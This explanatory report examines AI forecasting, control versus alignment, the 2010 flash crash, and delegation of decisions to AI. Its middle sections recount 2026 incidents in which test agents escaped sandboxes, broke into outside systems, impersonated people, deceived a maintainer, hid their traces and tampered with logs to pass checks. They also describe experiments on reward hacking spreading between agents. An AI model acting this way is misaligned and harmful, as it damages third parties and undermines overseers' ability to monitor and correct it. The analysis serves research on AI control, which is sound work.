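AI forecasts could affect who makes decisions even if they are no better than human forecasts. Alexander bought one for $8 and received it in five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A ministry that can rarely afford human forecasters could consult AI about every decision and come to depend on it.

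An AI choosing policies would need to know what each one would cause, which is harder than predicting an election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won. Experts told him that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, though they had no current measurements.

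### Can AI outpersuade people?

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters because in many takeover scenarios, AI systems persuade people to help them.

There is much less evidence about this prediction, which remains largely untested. In a 2025 experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent in online debates when it had personal details about the person it was debating. But changing their opinion on a public issue has few consequences for most people, and the human debaters were not trained persuaders. Reports that link chatbots to users' suicides concern much more serious harm, but they don't compare the chatbot with a trained person.

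### Would self-improvement remove the speed limits?

Alexander considers recursive self-improvement the main disagreement and was surprised that the essay says so little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the guide that they do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. Even with a better model, researchers still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish, and a hospital still has to decide whether to use the model.

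Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why such obstacles matter:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the fraction of the total time spent on the part AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to find the molecule and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, then p is 0.2 and s is 100. The whole process is about 1.25 times faster, and even an instant search would save only two years.

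The result is different if AI can speed up most of the work. If 90% of an AI research project consists of thinking and programming, making that part 100 times faster makes the whole project about nine times faster. The AI Futures Project expects this to be roughly the case for AI companies, because they can do so much of their research on their own computers. It also thinks that very capable systems could reduce outside delays, for example by helping companies influence the officials who regulate them.

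Narayanan and Kapoor also see obstacles within AI research. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers, so a large increase in AI-written research might not bring a similar increase in new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do a gradually growing share of AI research, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project also expects gradual growth, but much faster.

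Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, but he takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously. He notes that cars changed the world but did not improve themselves. He cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who put the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60%. Thompson thinks the first country to have it might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

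Slow adoption would offer little protection against that, because only one government or company would need to have the system. Similarly, one group with a capable model could launch cyberattacks on thousands of organisations that had never used AI, and those slow to update their software would be the easiest targets.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about speed. They think people can control AI systems without aligning them, and write in the guide that doing so does not seem particularly hard. They support alignment training, which has made chatbots less harmful, but do not want to rely on it.

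Suppose a bank lets an AI agent trade shares. Following the principle of least privilege from computer security, the bank gives the agent only the access it needs. The agent can trade certain shares worth up to $10 million in total, but it cannot raise that limit or move money out of the account. Auditors test it on data from past crashes before the bank uses it, and again every few months. Other software monitors its trades and alerts staff to anything unusual, and its trading stops automatically if it loses $500,000 in a day. A misaligned agent could still lose the bank a lot of money, but it would find it much harder to ruin the bank.

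They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail these early tests. But the tests might not catch a system that behaved well until it had more power, which is the kind Carlsmith worries about.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading shows how such controls can work when nobody fully understands how the programs will interact. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

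The two US market regulators published a joint account that September. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule was less cautious than it seemed. The program would sell more only when the market was busier, but a busy market does not always have many real buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-speed traders then passed the same contracts back and forth, volume might reach 40,000, and the program would try to sell 3,600. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

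At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such safeguard, and some traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

In June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading in a share if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down began replacing this rule in 2013. For most of the day, it allows most large companies' shares to trade only within 5% of their average price over the past five minutes. A share that has averaged $50 can therefore trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If it stays at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

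Regulators also revised the rules for halting the whole market, which were introduced after the 1987 crash but were not triggered in 2010. Trading now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, as happened four times in March 2020. *Useful Is Not Governable* describes these rules as practical ways to interrupt a disorderly process before it becomes self-reinforcing.

None of these rules requires anyone to understand a trading program's goal, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the safeguards for individual shares came only after the crash, and on 24 August 2015 they triggered almost 1,300 trading halts, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

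An AI agent could also be much harder to stop than a trading program. A trading program's orders all pass through an exchange, which can reject them, but an agent might act through email, websites and code, with no single place to block it. An agent could also do harm that can't be reversed, such as releasing stolen medical records, whereas exchanges could cancel the trades of 6 May. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* warns that AI agents could learn to pursue harmful aims without triggering safeguards, which the programs of 2010 were not trying to avoid.

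Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by putting the limits outside the agent's control. The agent at the bank can't use persuasion to exceed a spending limit that it has no permission to change, though it might learn to cause harm within that limit. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which they discussed in a later essay, tested this kind of containment.

The AI Futures Project agrees that these controls are valuable at first. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, even a mediocre control system gives people time to find something better. But the group compares a very capable misaligned system to a spy. The CIA has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees work for Russia, because a clever insider can find gaps in the rules. If that comparison is right, companies will eventually need to know their AI systems' goals.

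### The cost of keeping people involved

Even effective safeguards can fail if companies that use them lose customers to faster competitors, like the insurer whose managers approved every large claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control does not require a person to approve everything. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes a person five minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 833 hours, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. Checking a random 2% would take about 17 hours, or two reviewers. But if ten of the 10,000 daily decisions are seriously wrong, the reviewers will find one only about every five days on average. That is enough to discover a pattern of mistakes, but not to prevent a single irreversible one.

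The essay also argues that companies have their own reasons to keep AI under control, because too many errors are bad for business. Self-driving cars offer some support for this. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after an accident led California to suspend their permits. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, outlasted both.

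But those accidents were easy to see, and they hurt the companies. A bank that gradually loses the staff who understand its lending decisions may suffer no harm for years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that in law and scientific research, competition can turn AI's gains into an arms race that benefits nobody. Two law firms might both use AI to write longer and longer briefs because whichever stopped first would be at a disadvantage.

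Trading halts avoid this problem because they stop every firm at once, whereas a firm that slowed only its own programs would lose trades to faster rivals. A national regulator could impose similar rules on banks or hospitals that use AI, but not on another country's army. The competition argument is therefore strongest where no authority can make all the rivals slow down together.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. That would keep people in charge only if they had the time and knowledge to overrule the systems. Otherwise, like the benefits caseworker, they would mostly approve what the systems recommended, even if AI spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

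### Where the authors say they could be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything, because their claims depend on the same view of how technology changes society.

They used to dismiss the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now accept that it has a real cause. People came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper, whereas new AI tools reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them. They still think most people and organisations will take a long time to change how they work.

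The essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. They decline to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project could not get them to name a date for what comes next. It guessed from the Industrial Revolution comparison that they had 50 to 100 years in mind, and replied that even a danger that distant would justify some preparation now.

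The thesis is hard to test because it has no dates. Narayanan and Kapoor say a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects, not slow technical progress. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 therefore do not refute it. One of their predictions would be wrong if AI gained a large and lasting lead over teams of trained forecasters, and rapid change in hospitals, courts and ministries would count against their main argument.

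They have also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. They acknowledge that if agents reached that point, it would be much harder to defend their claim that people and institutions, rather than technical ability, set the pace of adoption.

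## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents being tested at four companies and a British government institute entered, or tried to enter, the computer systems of real organisations. In the cases with the fullest public accounts, testers had given the agents a hacking exercise and switched off safeguards that protect released models.

### OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and the wiki

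The largest incident began in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must hack a piece of software to retrieve a secret code. Its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they turned an internal software store into a message board, got online, and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers. On the board, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

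Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra had expected to find a few agents leaving one another notes. In comments quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), she said that about 1,200 agents had communicated, 700 of them had worked together on the attack, and one board had accumulated more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

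According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task within four hours. But some had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scoring software also checked how they got the answer. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

OpenAI staff had noticed some of the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents, which by then also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents had obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI said the incident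 did not affect its customers' data.

Another case became public in early September. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on their tasks. From 26 May, they made some edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. The harm Techdirt describes is unauthorised editing and impersonation, but OpenAI had apparently known for months without disclosing it.

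### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three break-ins. Staff found a fourth, from January, while collecting records for METR in August. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret code. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

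| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in the public library that supplies most Python programs | 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's | It copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
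| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real | Unauthorised access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |

Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited what it saw to make it more obvious that the outside world was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

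Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. The research model decided to stop, but it continued the attack in most reruns, which makes that decision less reassuring.

### The cases at AISI, Meta and Google

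The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions.

In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no real-world harm, though AISI said that several cases came close to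 causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's finding about concealment holds for the four cases Anthropic studied, but in AISI's test the same model covered up what it had done.

In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had found a way around another company's security, as Veiga reported. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Meta and Google both confirmed that the break-ins happened during tests.

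### Leaky test environments or misaligned models?

LeCun, who blamed badly built sandboxes, also called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Many security specialists agree with him about the cause. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the failure to monitor and control tests was surprisingly easy to fix.

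They are right that better isolation would have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out of their test environments. At AISI, isolation did not fail, because the agent had permission to use the internet. It invented people and deceived a stranger without being told to.

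LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked is also too strong. One agent wrote that its task was to attack the test software and that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. It paused, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agents were still pursuing a test score, as LeCun supposes, but they recognised in at least some of their written reasoning that the methods were not allowed.

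Other critics object mainly to the word "rogue". In the Techdirt essay, Glyn Moody thinks the term makes software sound human and hides more important issues, though he finds the agents' impersonation of people worrying. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare AI systems to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a Noema essay by Archer with Nobel Suhendra (2026), goes further and argues that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it assumes a system that has general intelligence but cannot see when carrying out an order has become absurd. People can step back from a plan that keeps failing and ask whether it still makes sense. Language models, on this view, are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their instructions have begun, so an agent that has started a hacking exercise keeps hacking.

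That argument describes the days spent on a non-existent check very well, but it fits the research model less well, since that model abandoned its plan at least once when it concluded that its targets were real. Even if the argument is right, the behaviour is not much safer, because Hugging Face's staff had to clean up the same servers whether the agents had rebelled or merely failed to reconsider.

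People worried about takeover see the incidents as early signs of what they feared. The agents acquired access and passwords, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts, and OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks to gather whatever might help the group. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards, Veiga reported.

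### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan think that people can keep control of AI without first aligning it, so they had to explain why the companies building it had failed to keep control. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published on 14 September, argues that security engineers and safety researchers have each understood part of the problem.

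Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the engineers that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they do not think old security methods are enough, because ordinary security software does not have to contain a program that keeps looking for new ways out, and more capable agents will be harder to contain. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it.

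They want funding for research on controlling more capable agents, for turning existing research into tools that developers can use, and for changing how companies are run so that staff use those tools. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with safety researchers that the need is urgent but, unlike them, think an extra dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because it could cause an endless list of harms. They think people should identify particular dangers and defend against each. Cyberattacks are the urgent one because agents can carry them out alone, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that AI will soon give attackers an advantage over defenders. Biological and military risks need their own defences.

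Anthropic's tests give some support to both priorities, alignment and monitoring. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that better training explains much of the difference. A 30% rate is still far too high to rely on alignment alone. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch the behaviour reliably.

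However, control and alignment are harder to separate than the essay's advice suggests. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 30% of runs and a monitor misses one attempt in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, a harmful attempt gets past the monitor in 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of runs. But another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too would have accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When the same bad reasoning causes both failures, multiplying the two rates understates the risk.

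Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in a single field such as hacking.

The first two admissions considerably weaken their original argument. They had expected the many steps between a laboratory and everyday use to give people time to correct problems. Those steps did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

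The continuity hypothesis holds that dangerous AI behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. Its proponents think the incidents of 2026 support it, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces, did little serious damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar case with the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell student released in 1988 to gauge the size of the internet. The worm brought thousands of computers to a halt, but the accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks.

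The warnings arrived early, but people were slow to notice some of them. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. The evidence that agents hide their traces badly also has a selection problem, because it would miss agents that hid them well. Some agents were already trying to hide their traces. AISI's agent rewrote its posts, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring software would accept their cheats.

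### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

OpenAI listed agents adopting goals from one another as one cause of the Hugging Face incident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a simpler version of this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

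Each agent had to write a short program, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

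| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The 33% is surprising because those agents had not yet seen anyone cheat. Vaid traced the cheating to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

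Agents seem to have treated the acceptance of a cheat partly as permission to copy it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But a cheat also shows other agents how to pass, which may be why so many copied it even after a rejection. A reviewer that catches nearly every cheat can therefore still leave a working example for the next agent to read.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated. Over the next few rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating ended at only 12%. Warnings worked much less well in teams whose record already included an accepted cheat, where 82% still cheated after a warning.

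The cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. In the large networks, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

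These experiments are the best evidence that an agent that nearly always follows the rules when a company tests it alone can still break them in a team. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens outside the laboratory, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one broken test. The agents cheated only to pass, so the results show how misconduct spreads but offer little evidence about whether agents seek power.

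### From a breached server to an economy or a government

The incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in general. Agents acted out of bounds in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%), but in only 6 of 141,006 in Anthropic's first review (about 0.004%). The two sets of tests differed in their models, tasks and internet access, and neither resembled everyday office use, such as asking an agent to book a meeting. Agents have also failed in ordinary use. Raghavan and Schneier mention one that ran into a problem during routine work for a company in April and deleted the company's database and all its backups.

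These agents also didn't have to hold on to what they had gained. OpenAI and AISI ended the activity by stopping test runs, and Anthropic found its cases by reading old records. If an agent broke into the ministry that pays childcare benefit and halted every payment overnight, the attack would be serious, but officials could disconnect the system and restore the records. To control the benefit, the agent would need to stay hidden for years or get officials, banks and courts to keep carrying out its decisions after they knew about it, and the 2026 incidents tested neither ability.

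The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, grades incidents on a scale whose top level, 5, is a fundamental compromise of control that corrective measures cannot reverse. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the summer's incidents at level 2, where, according to IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the behaviour is still sporadic or several research findings point to the same problem. This grade seems fair. Reaching level 5 would take new abilities and a much larger failure by people, and the scale does not measure how likely either is.

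The incidents matter to the takeover argument mainly as evidence about motive. Thorstad found no example of a system that came close to accepting the end of human power to achieve its goals, and there is still none. But critics can no longer say that agents gather access and deceive people only in contrived scenarios, because these agents did both to strangers for the sake of a test score.

The incidents bear less on gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions lawfully and no break-in is needed. But the agents were hard to supervise, and that problem carries over. OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed records of what their agents did and wrote, and still took weeks or months to understand some of it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. A benefits ministry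 would probably have fewer experts and poorer records. Vaid's results suggest that if its agents learned from one another's closed cases, and one got away with refusing families without reading their payslips, the others might soon do the same.

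## Which decisions have people already handed to AI?

Researchers worried about AI control stress how quickly delegation to AI is growing, while sceptics stress how much people still check. An AI system may advise a person who then decides, act once a person has approved, or act without anyone approving the particular decision. Many published figures don't distinguish between these cases, so a claim that AI "does" some share of a company's work could refer to any of them.

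### Lending, buying, trading and hiring

Some companies automated whole decisions long before AI agents existed.

| Decision | Example | Who decides each case |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Upstart, an American lending company that assesses borrowers with machine learning | The system, for more than 90% of loans in 2025 |
| Buying from suppliers | A 2021 pilot at Walmart Canada, in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached deals with 64% of them | The chatbot, within limits that human buyers had set |
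| Shopping | The checkout that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025 | The shopper, who confirms the purchase |
| Trading | Programs like those involved in the crash of May 2010 | The program, within limits that its owner and the exchange set |
| Hiring | Workday's software, which helps employers screen applications | Disputed in court |

Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies discriminating and says employers make the decisions. Both could be partly right. If a manager interviews only the applicants the software ranks highly, a person approves every hire, but perhaps nobody looks at the applicants it ranks low.

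Most of these systems make one narrow kind of decision many times. A lender can work out what the system's mistakes cost on average and adjust it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to do. That protects the lender better than it protects a borrower the system wrongly refuses.

These examples cannot show how common unsupervised decisions are. Industry-wide figures are scarce, and companies have little reason to publish how many decisions nobody checks.

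### What chat records show

Records of how people use AI models cover far more kinds of work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten of businesses' interactions with Claude through their own software were automated. Anthropic found that just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, which people use directly, were collaborative.

"Automated" here means that someone hands over a task and takes the result with little discussion. Suppose a company uses software to send Claude 1,000 invoices and ask which look wrong. This would appear in the records as automation whether an accountant checked every answer or the company refused to pay the invoices Claude picked out.

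People who program with Claude still make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic found this in about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. For instance, a person may decide that a website needs a login page and leave Claude to decide how to store the passwords. Claude's decision could matter more if hackers attack the site.

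In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of its data (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations in which someone wanted something done involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Legal and financial questions were especially likely to be consequential. But people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote before using it.

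This is the best evidence that most direct use is still closer to advice than to delegation. But the researchers could not read the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they saw only the totals. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch.

### AI companies

AI companies have delegated more decisions to AI than most companies have, including in the work that recursive self-improvement would depend on. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work that Claude led.

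Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic estimated a share of all research work, so the two figures don't conflict. People may still have checked the remaining 12%. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

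The companies' statements about what this delegation achieves are harder to reconcile. In October DeepMind said its progress had not sped up significantly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. He may have been using the term loosely, since the article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

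METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face incident, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

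Choosing what to study next gives a researcher more control over a project than writing its code does. Anthropic has tested Claude on such choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's judgment matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If researchers start routinely accepting Claude's suggestions, they could lose influence over the direction of research while still approving each step.

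Checking AI-written code is already difficult. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites figures from a securities filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500, reading them at 500 lines an hour would take nine hours. An engineer who also has other work must skim the code, check a sample or let another AI system read it. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

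Other firms have the same problem. A study of more than 700 software firms found that AI agents led developers to produce much more code, but the firms did not release more software (Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software*, 2026). Requests for review nearly doubled and reviews took 49% longer, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of the same study. The delay suggests that reviewers were doing more than clicking "approve", which is mildly good news for human control, but it also gives firms a reason to review less. Some of Anthropic's staff worry that they are becoming less able to supervise what Claude produces, according to the company's *Societal Impacts*.

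Claims that AI worked entirely alone need careful checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $916, with no human guidance or corrections during the final run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had also changed the set-up after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and it did not say whether anyone had approved actions or restarted agents by hand. They still accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

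### Jobs and income

If companies were already replacing people with AI on a large scale, employment data should show it. Such replacement matters to the gradual scenario because people whose work is needed can put pressure on employers and governments.

The clearest warning sign concerns young workers. In the Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If their peers' employment had grown from 100 to 110, for example, theirs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. The same researchers reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work.

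The Banque de France found a similar but milder pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment in those occupations has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

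The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. None finds that economies have stopped needing workers, and the two that find an effect find it among people starting their careers. Employers may find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss someone, so either a wider change or a temporary slump could appear first in hiring. Official statistics are slow to settle the question because, as the researcher Joel Becker says in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, they describe what happened months earlier.

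Even if total employment holds up, a lasting fall in junior hiring would leave fewer people with the experience to catch an AI system's mistakes, as would happen at a law firm that stopped training junior lawyers.

Workers' share of income has fallen too, though AI is unlikely to be the main cause. In American businesses outside farming, it was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed. If the share kept falling as companies automated more, that would fit the gradual scenario, but economists would still have to separate AI's effect from those of trade, weaker unions and the growing market share of large companies.

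AI is spreading through existing jobs. By January 2026, people could use AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% a year earlier, according to Anthropic research reported in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the users who automated most of their work expected AI to take over more of their tasks but were also the most optimistic. This counts slightly against Jedlička's argument that people will resist AI if they expect to lose work to it, though Claude users who choose to automate are hardly typical workers.

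### Albania's AI minister

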